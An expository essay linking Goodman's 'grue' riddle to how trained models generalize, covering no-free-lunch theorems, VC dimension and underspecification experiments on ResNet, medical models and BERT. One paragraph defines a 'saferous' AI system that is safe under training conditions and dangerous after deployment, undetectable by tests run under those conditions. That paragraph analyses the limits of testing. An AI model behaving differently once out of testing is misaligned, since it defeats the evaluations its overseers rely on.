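# Goodman's new riddle of induction and how trained models generalize

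## The grue problem and what it means for a model to generalize

The new riddle of induction is the problem of which patterns in past observations we may extend to cases not yet observed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first posed it in a short paper in 1946 and gave it its famous form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". Any finite set of observations fits many generalizations that disagree about the next case. Goodman asked why some of them are reasonable to rely on while others, which fit just as well, are absurd. A similar question arises in machine learning, because a program that learns from examples must also extend one of the many patterns that fit them.

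### Hume's question and Goodman's

Goodman was building on David Hume, who raised the original problem of induction in 1739 and again in 1748. The problem is how to justify inductive inferences, which go from the observed to the unobserved. In an example from Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, which seems to justify expecting the next similar piece to nourish them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) presents Hume's difficulty as a dilemma. Nobody can prove by deduction that the unobserved will resemble the observed, because bread could stop nourishing people tomorrow without contradiction. Defending induction on the grounds that it has usually worked in the past begs the question, because that defense is itself an inductive inference.

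Goodman thought that Hume was right, but that this mattered less than people supposed because deduction is in the same position. A deduction counts as justified when it follows the rules of logic, and those rules are justified by their agreement with the deductions people accept, after some adjustment to both the rules and the deductions. Goodman held that nobody can ask for more than this in logic or in induction, so the remaining task is to write down the rules of induction.

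That job is very hard. An obvious first rule is that instances support a generalization. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, gives an example: emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1,000, therefore all emeralds are green. The argument looks good because its premises are instances of its conclusion.

But instances do not always support a generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes Goodman's own contrast. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son gives no support to the claim that all the men in the room are. Goodman called generalizations of the copper kind lawlike and those of the third-son kind accidental. Lawlike generalizations gain support from their instances and also hold in counterfactual cases,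 so if the thing in someone's hand were copper, it would conduct. But even if every man in the room is a third son, it does not follow that another man would have been one had he walked in. The two generalizations have the same grammatical form ("all A are B"), so no rule based only on form can separate them.

### What "grue" means

Goodman's colour word, "grue", shows that the third-son case is harder than it looks, even though its generalization is about one particular room.

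The definitions of grue and bleen depend on a fixed future time *t*. A thing is **grue** if and only if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. A thing is **bleen** if and only if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or it is green and nobody examines it before *t*.

Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds, all before *t*, and recorded each as green. Every one of them is also grue, so the gemmologist could just as truthfully have recorded "this emerald is grue" each time. If instances support a generalization, these records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first generalization predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Nobody expects it to be blue, and the riddle is to explain why not. Other times and colours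 give infinitely many more predicates that fit the records, so the rule that instances support generalizations would justify almost any prediction.

A grue thing doesn't have to change colour at *t*, though people often misread the definition that way. A green emerald examined last year is grue, and it will remain both green and grue after *t*. A blue stone that lies underground until after *t* is also grue, and it was blue all along. The grue hypothesis implies that emeralds examined before *t* are green and all others are blue.

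Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, notes that "green before 2000, blue afterwards" is not the original definition, and that some proposed solutions work only against that version. For example, if grue things had to change colour, one could object that stones do not change colour without a cause, and that no known cause would act on all emeralds at once. This objection does not apply to Goodman's own definition, which does not require anything to change colour. The objector would still have to explain why unexamined emeralds should be green like the examined ones, which is the question at issue. The misreading persists in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), a learning theory paper that defines grue as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter".

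The riddle does not depend on the time *t*. Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), where the riddle first appeared, uses marbles instead of emeralds and does not contain the word "grue". Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day, when the war in Europe ended in May 1945. Every marble is red. "S" means "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and non-red". All ninety-nine marbles are S, and if the hundredth is S too, it will not be red. Goodman then redefines "S" as "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100". This version involves no time and no order among the marbles, but the difficulty is the same. The construction needs only some fact that separates the cases already seen from at least one case not yet seen, and with a trained model that fact is seldom a date.

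### The symmetry argument

A natural objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a particular time, while "green" just names a colour. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a careful version of this objection in 1947. He held that predicates fit for induction are purely qualitative, and that a predicate whose definition has to refer to a particular place or time is "positional" and therefore unfit.

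Goodman's answer is that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Begin with English, where "green" and "blue" are basic. The definitions of the two odd predicates are then:

- grue = examined before *t* and green, or not so examined and blue
- bleen = examined before *t* and blue, or not so examined and green

Both mention *t*. Now imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words and who want to translate "green". They can first collect everything that is grue and examined before *t*. By the definition of grue, these are exactly the green things examined before *t*. Next they collect everything that is bleen and not examined before *t*. By the definition of bleen, these are exactly the remaining green things. Put the two collections together and the result is all the green things there are, and no others. The same steps work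 for blue:

- green = examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen
- blue = examined before *t* and bleen, or not so examined and grue

In this second dictionary, "green" is defined by reference to a time and "grue" is not. The two pairs of definitions have the same structure. Carnap's test gives a result only after someone has chosen the basic vocabulary, so it can't justify choosing "green" over "grue". The objection that "grue" is an artificial either-or compound fails for the same reason, since "green" is an either-or compound in the second dictionary.

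This argument shows that the difference between "green" and "grue", whatever it is, does not lie in the form of their definitions. It does not show that "grue" is as good a predicate as "green", and Goodman never believed that it was.

The blog post *proving grues temporality* (2008) argues that the way people apply the word "grue" shows that it really does depend on time, even if the grue language defines it without mentioning time. After *t*, an English speaker can tell what colour an emerald is by looking at it in good light. A grue-speaker can look for as long as they like and will still have to ask when somebody first observed the emerald before they can say whether it is grue.

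This asymmetry is real, and Goodman's argument about definitions does not remove it, but it does not solve the riddle by itself. A solution would need a further premise, roughly that people may extend only those properties that they can detect by inspecting the thing itself, without knowing its history. That premise is too strong. Whether a child has had a measles vaccine is a fact about the child's history, and we often have to ask a parent to find out, yet it supports excellent predictions. Since some predicates that depend on history are fine, dependence on history cannot be what is wrong with "grue".

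### Projected and projectible

Goodman distinguished from the start between regularities that are **projected**, meaning someone in fact extends them to new cases, and those that are **projectible**, meaning they may legitimately be extended. In the marble example, nobody can project both "red" and "S", since that would mean expecting the hundredth marble to be red and not red. We can observe that everyone projects "red", but *A Query on Confirmation* ends without explaining what makes it projectible. Goodman wrote that people use practical criteria to select the patterns they project, and that these criteria "so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

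Another example from the same paper shows how much depends on the selection. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and in ninety-six tosses every third ball, and only every third, has been red. It seems an observer should be very confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red, red. But under a theory of confirmation based on observed frequencies, the confidence depends on how the evidence is described. If it is described toss by toss, a third of the balls were red, so the prediction gets 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15 per cent. If it is described in groups of three, all thirty-two groups had the predicted pattern, so the prediction gets the maximum, 1. Goodman also rules out simply using the description that leaves out least. If the ninety-six colours had come in no order, one could treat the whole sequence as a single pattern, and the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses will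 repeat it exactly would also get 1.

Evidence therefore supports a prediction only relative to a way of categorizing that evidence. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations among its sentences, and that a system of categories cannot be true or false. His account of which categories are right appeals to entrenchment, which is how often people have already projected a predicate (or another one true of the same things). Scorzato (2025) reports in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book appeared, and that many philosophers doubt there is one. Scorzato also finds the new riddle more disturbing than the old one, because people might learn to live without a guarantee about the future, but in the new riddle they cannot even state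 the assumptions on which they already act.

### Learning from examples

Machine learning lets researchers study the riddle by experiment. In **supervised learning**, developers collect examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or "dog". They also choose a large family of candidate functions, where a function is any rule that assigns a label to every possible input. A neural network is one such family. It is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights gives a different function. **Training** automatically adjusts the weights, little by little, until the network's outputs match the labels on the examples.

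A good match on the training examples is weak evidence by itself that a network generalizes, because the network might have stored the answers one by one. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the trained network on them, which is called the **held-out test**. A network that does well in training but badly on the held-out test has overfitted.

The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. Statisticians describe that source as a probability distribution, the **training distribution**, which fixes how likely each kind of input is. Once people use the model, its inputs may come from a different source, such as another camera, hospital or year. This difference is a **distribution shift**, and inputs from the new source are **out-of-distribution**. So "the model generalizes" can mean that it does well on new examples from the old source,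 or that it does well on examples from a new one. The classic theorems of learning theory, which date from the 1980s, concern the first kind of generalization. Aaronson and colleagues point out that these theorems depend essentially on the assumption that the source stays the same.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts from Hume's point that logic alone does not guarantee any connection between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. Every prediction about unseen data therefore rests on some assumption about how the two are related. Such assumptions are called **inductive bias**, and they lead a learner to favour one function when many fit the data it has seen. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without one could not predict anything. A neural network's inductive bias is implicit in the design of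 the formula, the procedure that adjusts the weights and the weights' starting values.

### A red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give an example that connects Goodman's riddle to how trained models generalize. Developers train a network to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. Later, the network receives photos in which that pixel is yellow.

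Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The developers want the network to compute *x*. Another possible function is *x* XOR *y*, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that computed this function would answer correctly if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer if it is yellow.

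| Photo | In the training data? | Answer under "cat or dog" (*x*) | Answer under "cat or dog, XOR pixel colour" (*x* XOR *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | No | Dog | Cat |

The two functions agree on every photo the developers have. They disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel, so on those photos one is always right and the other always wrong. The function *x* corresponds to "green", *x* XOR *y* to "grue", and having a red pixel to "examined before *t*". Some photos have a red pixel and others a yellow one, but no photo's pixel changes, so the example matches Goodman's definition of grue better than the colour-changing one that the same paper gives.

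The symmetry argument also holds here. Let *z* be *x* XOR *y*. Then *x* is *z* XOR *y*, because flipping an answer twice restores it. A learner that had *z* among its basic building blocks would have to combine it with the pixel to get "cat or dog". Trained on the same red-pixel photos, it would settle on *x* XOR *y*. The objection that a grue-speaker has to ask when somebody first saw the emerald doesn't apply, because the pixel is part of the photo and the network has everything it needs to compute either function.

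Aaronson and colleagues chose this case because nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way. A real network would almost certainly go on labelling cats as cats, but we still need to explain why it projects that function and not the other. The training photos cannot explain this, since they fit both functions. The difficulty of building the unwanted function into a network cannot explain it either, since that function is barely harder to build in than the wanted one. Even when the training data, the later inputs and the family of candidate functions are all fixed, success after the shift still depends on which functions the learning procedure favours by default.

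## Why neither the data nor a held-out test can single out one function

The red-pixel training photos determine the answers for only two of the four kinds of photo, so four functions fit them: "cat or dog", its XOR rival, one that answers "cat" whenever the pixel is yellow, and one that answers "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow. Two of the four label a yellow-pixel cat a cat and two label it a dog, and this even split is not specific to the example.

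### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues state the general result. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of *m* inputs, where *m* is less than *n*. Then exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit those labels. For any unseen input and any label, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give that label to that input.

A function is a list with one label for each of the *n* inputs. The data fix *m* entries, and each of the other *n* − *m* entries can hold any of the *k* labels, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ lists fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves *n* − *m* − 1 free entries, and so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ lists, whichever label is chosen. Each label therefore appears at that input in 1/*k* of the functions that fit the data.

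Their worked example uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which the only numbers are 0 to 18 and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19. Someone observes that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. What is *f*(0)? Most people will guess 0, because they guess that *f*(*x*) = *x*. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers at 0 has 19¹⁵ of them (about 15 quintillion) behind it. One of the rivals is

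*g*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), which multiplies out to *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9.

The product of the three brackets is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so *g* agrees with the identity function there. At 0 the product is −352, and adding 361 (19 × 19) gives 9. Since 19 is prime, the product is not zero at any other input, so the two functions disagree at all sixteen unseen inputs.

Counting functions does not by itself favor a straight line over *g*, because the count depends on how the functions are grouped. Some cubic will fit any three points, and there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less but only 361 straight lines, so on this grouping it means more when a line fits. But *g* also belongs to a family of just 361 functions, the cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*² and differ only in their last two coefficients. This family is exactly as hard to fit to three points as the lines are.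 Nobody would have chosen it before seeing the data, but that is a fact about what people find natural, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that without this preference the two families are in a formally symmetric position. Preferring a low degree does not work as a general rule either, because some functions that are easy to describe need a polynomial of high degree. For example, the function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is zero at ten inputs without being zero everywhere, so no polynomial of degree below ten can match it.

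A held-out test doesn't single out one function either. Suppose a tester holds back three more inputs. A function picked at random from those that fit the training data has only a 1 in 6,859 chance of passing. A tester who keeps picking until one passes has still found just one of the 19¹³ functions that fit six observations instead of three. Those functions again split equally among the labels at each of the remaining thirteen inputs.

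### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. An algorithm learns from the correct labels for six kinds and has to label the other two. The correct labels for those two could be any of four combinations. Whatever the algorithm answers, it gets both labels right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four, its error is 1/2, the same as for tossing a coin.

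Wolpert's theorem covers any finite set of inputs and labels that depend partly on chance. Every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training set when the error is averaged uniformly over all possible learning situations. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. For example, he argued that cross-validation, which scores several candidates on held-out data and keeps the best, has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

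Computer scientists, including Wolpert, often describe the theorem as a mathematical version of Hume's problem. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues from its proof that it formalizes Goodman's riddle instead. The proof pairs any yes-or-no concept *C* that an algorithm learns well with a twin, *C*′, that agrees with *C* on every training example and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same function, and whatever accuracy it gains over guessing on *C* it loses on *C*′. *C* corresponds to "green" and *C*′ to "grue". Lauc adds that the problem is that too much can be learned from experience, not that nothing can be, and this was arguably Goodman's point.

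Lauc's "Goodman, not Hume" seems to be half right. The construction is Goodman's, since the twin is his predicate with "in the training set" in place of "examined before *t*". (With more than two labels, "the opposite answer" no longer picks out a single twin, but that only adds rivals.) Lauc concedes that Goodman built one awkward predicate while the theorem covers all learners and all concepts, and tries to close the gap by restating the riddle as the claim that any inductive strategy's accuracy on unseen cases averages 0.5 over all possible languages. But Goodman never averaged over languages. He asked what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not, and the twin is enough to raise that question. The average is meant to support a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm is better than any other, which sounds much more like Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to the first, deductive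 half of Hume's dilemma, because the theorems show that an algorithm can fail without any contradiction.

### The uniform average

The average is also the weakest step in Wolpert's argument. Giving every labelling of the unseen inputs the same weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each label separately. The labels already seen then carry no information about the others, so no algorithm can beat guessing. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that the assumption defines a universe "in which learning is impossible". Gerhard Schurz has since argued that equal weights are not neutral, because anyone who adopts them is certain in advance that the world is irregular.

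Wolpert answered this by arguing that unequal weights might favour one algorithm, but other unequal weights would favour its rival, and averaging over all possible weightings restores the tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption of equal weights to the weightings themselves, where it needs defending as much as before. Wolpert also argued that the user of an algorithm must show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that the burden of proof is Wolpert's, because he claims that all algorithms are equivalent, and that he must therefore justify both the equal weights and the idea that the universe has an objective probability distribution over learning situations.

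The critics have the stronger argument here, but they can't settle the matter by counting either. A no-free-lunch result also holds for restricted sets of functions that are closed under permutation, meaning that if a set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's labels among the inputs. Lauc notes that only a tiny fraction of sets meet this condition. That is good news for learners only if every set gets the same weight, since only then does the tiny fraction make the set that describes the real world very unlikely to meet the condition. The critics rejected just this kind of assumption.

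Two results do not depend on averaging. One is the counting proposition, which involves no probabilities. The other is a weaker theorem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend in place of Wolpert's: for any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the first algorithm sees at most half of the possible inputs and has an expected error above 1/4, while the second makes no mistakes. The theorem does not establish how common such situations are, but it does show that an algorithm which extends patterns successfully has a bias that happens to suit its task, and that this bias did not come from the data it was given.

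### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the standard algorithms can still be justified despite this, because most of them were never meant to run on data alone. They take a second input, a "model", which here means the set of functions the algorithm may choose from (also called a hypothesis class). The user supplies this set, and with it the inductive bias. Such an algorithm should be judged by how well it does relative to whatever set it is given.

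Empirical risk minimization, the simplest of these methods, picks the function in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the set is finite with size |*F*|, and the *n* examples are independent draws from one distribution, then the expected error of the chosen function exceeds that of the best function in the set by at most √(ln|*F*| / 2*n*). For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst function in the set. In this sense the first method is better, and a similar argument favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

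This is a convincing reply to Wolpert, but it helps much less with Goodman's riddle. When two functions both fit the training data perfectly, empirical risk minimization chooses between them by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If the set of candidate functions contains both "cat or dog" and its XOR rival, that rule determines how yellow-pixel photos are classified. If the set contains only one of them, the person who drew it up has already made the choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of set still needs a justification, and that anyone who keeps asking for one will soon be back at the general problem of induction. They add that separating the method from the model at all is contentious in deep learning.

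Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to choosing a set of functions by its track record. They treat each past problem as an input and the whole function that solved it as the label. There are then *k*ⁿ possible labels, and by the same proposition, every possible solution to the next problem has an equal share of the sequences of solutions that fit the record. For example, if preferring straight lines has worked on the first hundred problems, then so has preferring straight lines for the first hundred problems and cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*² after that.

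They apply the same reasoning to evolution, which many people would credit for our good instincts about patterns. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those whose function returns that number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so every creature alive after day three handles those correctly. But if the founding population contained every function in equal proportion, selection on those three inputs doesn't change how the population responds to the others. When a new number comes up on day four, 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, the same rate as guessing.

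The equal proportions are a biological version of the uniform average, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not believe that life began that way. Functions that simple mechanisms can compute were probably more common from the start. (Their own theory of learning, a version of Solomonoff induction, likewise gives more weight to shorter programs.) The example shows that evolution can produce good biases only from a population that was already uneven in the right direction, so an appeal to past success always leaves some earlier bias unexplained.

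### What the classical guarantee promises

Held-out tests are still useful because a function with a high error is unlikely to pass a large one. Suppose that the test examples are independent draws from the training distribution, and let the error of a function be the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw. A function with an error above ε has at least an ε chance of mislabelling each example, so it labels all *n* examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If its error is above 5 per cent, it passes a test of 100 examples less than 0.6 per cent of the time. This holds whatever the true function is, but the developers must choose the function before they look at the test, unlike the tester who kept picking until something passed.

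Training is harder to analyse because the algorithm picks its function after seeing the examples. For a finite set of functions, one can add up the chances that each inaccurate function fits all the examples. Given a million functions and 2,000 training examples, the probability that any function with an error above 1 per cent fits them all is below 0.2 per cent. This sum is useless for infinite sets. In the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in the Soviet Union, found the quantity that replaces the number of functions, which is now called the VC dimension.

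A set of yes-or-no functions **shatters** a group of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some function in the set produces that labelling. The **VC dimension** of the set is the size of the largest group it shatters. Consider rules of the form "flag a patient whose temperature is at least *a*", where *a* can be any number. A single patient at 38 degrees can be flagged (*a* = 37) or not (*a* = 39), so these rules shatter one point. They cannot shatter two, because no rule flags the cooler of two patients without also flagging the warmer, and two patients with the same temperature always get the same label. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many rules. By contrast, sine curves with adjustable height and frequency have an infinite VC dimension, because they can shatter arbitrarily large groups of points.

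Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) state the central theorem in their review of the book *Reliable Reasoning*. If the VC dimension is finite, one can calculate in advance how many examples empirical risk minimization needs to return, with any desired probability below 1, a function whose error is within ε of the lowest in the set. If some function in the set makes no errors, the returned function's error is at most ε. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such number of examples exists. The theorem holds whatever the probability distribution is, as long as it does not change.

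In the red-pixel example, the training distribution gives yellow-pixel photos a probability of zero, so "cat or dog" and its XOR rival both have zero error and tie on every training set and held-out test, whatever its size. The theorem holds for both functions, so it can't be used to determine which one training has returned. Including a few yellow-pixel photos helps little. If one photo in 10,000 has a yellow pixel, the rival's error is 0.01 per cent, which would count as excellent on any ordinary test, and a held-out set of 1,000 photos has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such photo.

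Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of this for AI safety. Let *E* be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system, and let "saferous" mean safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. A system trained on safe responses is then also trained on saferous ones, and more tests under *E* cannot distinguish safe from saferous.

### Harman and Kulkarni's answer to Goodman

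Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni of Princeton University, whose book Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reviewed, proposed in 2007 that VC theory answers part of the philosophical problem of induction. Their summary in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009) starts from the idea that to justify an inductive method is to assess its reliability. They call empirical risk minimization "enumerative induction" and say that it makes sense only if the set of rules is significantly limited, since otherwise it permits every inference about new cases. According to Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, Harman and Kulkarni interpret Goodman's projectibility in two ways. It may be a restriction that allows only projectible hypotheses into the set, or it may be a matter of degree, as in Vapnik's structural risk minimization. That method arranges the rules in nested sets of increasing VC dimension and balances a rule's fit to the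 data against how late in the sequence it first appears.

The theorem is useful because it specifies how strictly a learner must limit the regularities it projects to get a guarantee of this kind. If every grue-like predicate is allowed, the set shatters samples of every size, and no amount of data is enough for the guarantee.

But the theorem does not determine which regularities to exclude. If we reverse each of the temperature rules for patients who arrive after time *t*, the new set also has a VC dimension of 1. Ebtekar and colleagues prove more generally that the VC dimension stays the same if we flip the answers of every rule in a set wherever some fixed function outputs "yes". This is because flipping turns different labellings into different labellings, so a set that could produce every labelling of a group of cases still can. We can flip each of the nested sets in structural risk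 minimization in the same way, so the "green" and "grue" sequences have the same VC dimensions at every step and come with the same guarantees. The set containing only "all emeralds are green" and the set containing only "all emeralds are grue" both have a VC dimension of 0, the lowest possible.

VC dimension applies to sets of rules, but Goodman asked about individual hypotheses. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends VC dimension as a robust measure of how simple a hypothesis class is. The flipped rules don't count against that, since the flipped set is no more flexible than the original. But one hypothesis belongs to many sets. Michael Strevens raised this difficulty in *Abstracta* using Newton's theory of gravity, which looks simple or not depending on the family of possible laws in which it is placed.

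An unchanging distribution is a strong assumption to rely on where VC dimension falls short. In the same symposium, Glenn Shafer recalled Leibniz's objection in 1703 to Jacob Bernoulli's hope of estimating the chances of death from past records. Leibniz wrote that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of observed deaths limits what may happen later. In a more modern example from Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes may be very accurate until the government introduces a laundry policy. Harman and Kulkarni replied to Shafer that conditions do change, but that the theory works well enough if they change slowly. They also said that they had never meant it as a complete account of inductive reasoning.

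That is a fair answer for many practical purposes, but it cannot answer Goodman, because whether the distribution has changed depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Suppose that emeralds first examined after *t* are green, like all those before. In terms of green and blue, the distribution has stayed the same. In terms of grue and bleen, it has changed completely, since every emerald examined before *t* was grue and every one first examined afterwards is bleen. If the later emeralds are blue instead, the distribution changes suddenly in terms of green and blue but stays the same in terms of grue and bleen. Someone who assumes that the distribution of colours will stay the same, or change only slowly, has therefore already chosen "green" over "grue".

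## Underspecification: equally accurate models that diverge after a shift

The counting argument proves that rivals to the intended function exist, but not that training ever produces one, so an engineer could accept the argument and still trust the held-out test.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, preprint 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure **underspecified** when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". The simplest way to look for this is to run the same training several times and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models may get the same held-out score and still behave differently on a new kind of input.

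In an underspecified problem, the right rule and a wrong one fit the data equally well, so some training runs may return the right one. This differs from overfitting, because the models do well on the held-out test. It also differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural mismatch between training and use, where the wrong rule fits the data better. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. A model that uses the mark will beat one that ignores it on that hospital's held-out scans, so good training will produce a model that uses it, and that model will fail at a hospital with other machines. Training again with a new seed won't help, because using the mark still improves accuracy on the first hospital's scans.

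If models retrained with new seeds give widely different results after a shift, the training procedure is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the data may have forced the rule on them, or a shared inductive bias may have led them all to one rule when others fit the data equally well.

The observation that many models can fit equally well is older. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a regression, and several of the resulting models may have nearly the same error but suggest different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman was mainly concerned with those conclusions, while D'Amour and colleagues are concerned with what the models do on a new distribution. They count a rival model only if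 the training procedure can return it.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

Their simplest example is the SIR model of an epidemic, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It has two parameters. One is β, the number of people an infected person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and the other is *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Infected people recover at a rate of 1/*D* per day, so early in the epidemic the number of infections grows roughly in proportion to e^((β − 1/*D*)*t*). Early case counts therefore reveal the difference β − 1/*D* and almost nothing else about the two parameters. Very different epidemics can share that difference:

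| β | *D* (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/*D* | Infections caused by each early case, β*D* | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.10 | 3 | 30% |

The last column gives the peak calculated from the model's equations, 1 − (1 + ln β*D*)/β*D*, for an epidemic that starts from very few cases. If a modeller fits the first few weeks and holds back some of those days as a test, all three rows pass. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted early data by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, the result depended on the starting guess for *D*. A study of how long patients stay infectious would show which row is right, but more early case counts would hardly help.

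### Training the same system again

D'Amour and colleagues then retrained real systems and gave the results **stress tests**, each of which checks for one way a model might go wrong. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in their seeds. On held-out photos from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. But a shift can greatly reduce accuracy without making the copies differ much more. On ObjectNet, whose photos show household objects in unusual positions, the average was 25.9 per cent and the standard deviation only 0.2 points. A larger classifier, pretrained on some 300 million images, did much better on pixelated photos, but its copies differed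 most on photos with altered contrast.

The medical cases have the same design. Networks that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease scored about equally on images from the camera types used in training, but their scores varied more on images from a new camera type. Another set of models used US veterans' health records to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. When and why a ward orders blood tests is informative for this prediction, but it partly reflects how the hospital runs. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded time of day and the selection of tests, the models switched some patients from "at risk" to "not at risk" and others the opposite way. Two models that differed only in random seed switched largely different patients.

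For language they used BERT, which Google released in 2018. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version (trained it further) twenty times on each task, which gave a hundred models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test compared sentences about a man or a woman with sentences about someone in a given occupation, and measured how closely the model's ratings followed the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

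### A hundred BERTs

The widest spread comes from an earlier experiment in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT a hundred times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final classifier varied between runs. All hundred models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI pairs. They also agreed on most individual pairs. Of the 9,815 tested, there were 6,526 that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

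McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of diagnostic sentences that tests whether a model answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. That rule does well on MNLI but fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19, where chance would give 50. All hundred models scored at least 93 per cent on overlapping pairs where entailment does hold, so the better models were not just answering "no" more often overall.

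But no model got more than 4 per cent right on passives, where the correct answer is that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". So the same training set produced one failure that varied with the seed and another that every run shared. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so we can't conclude from the shared failure that the MNLI data made it inevitable.

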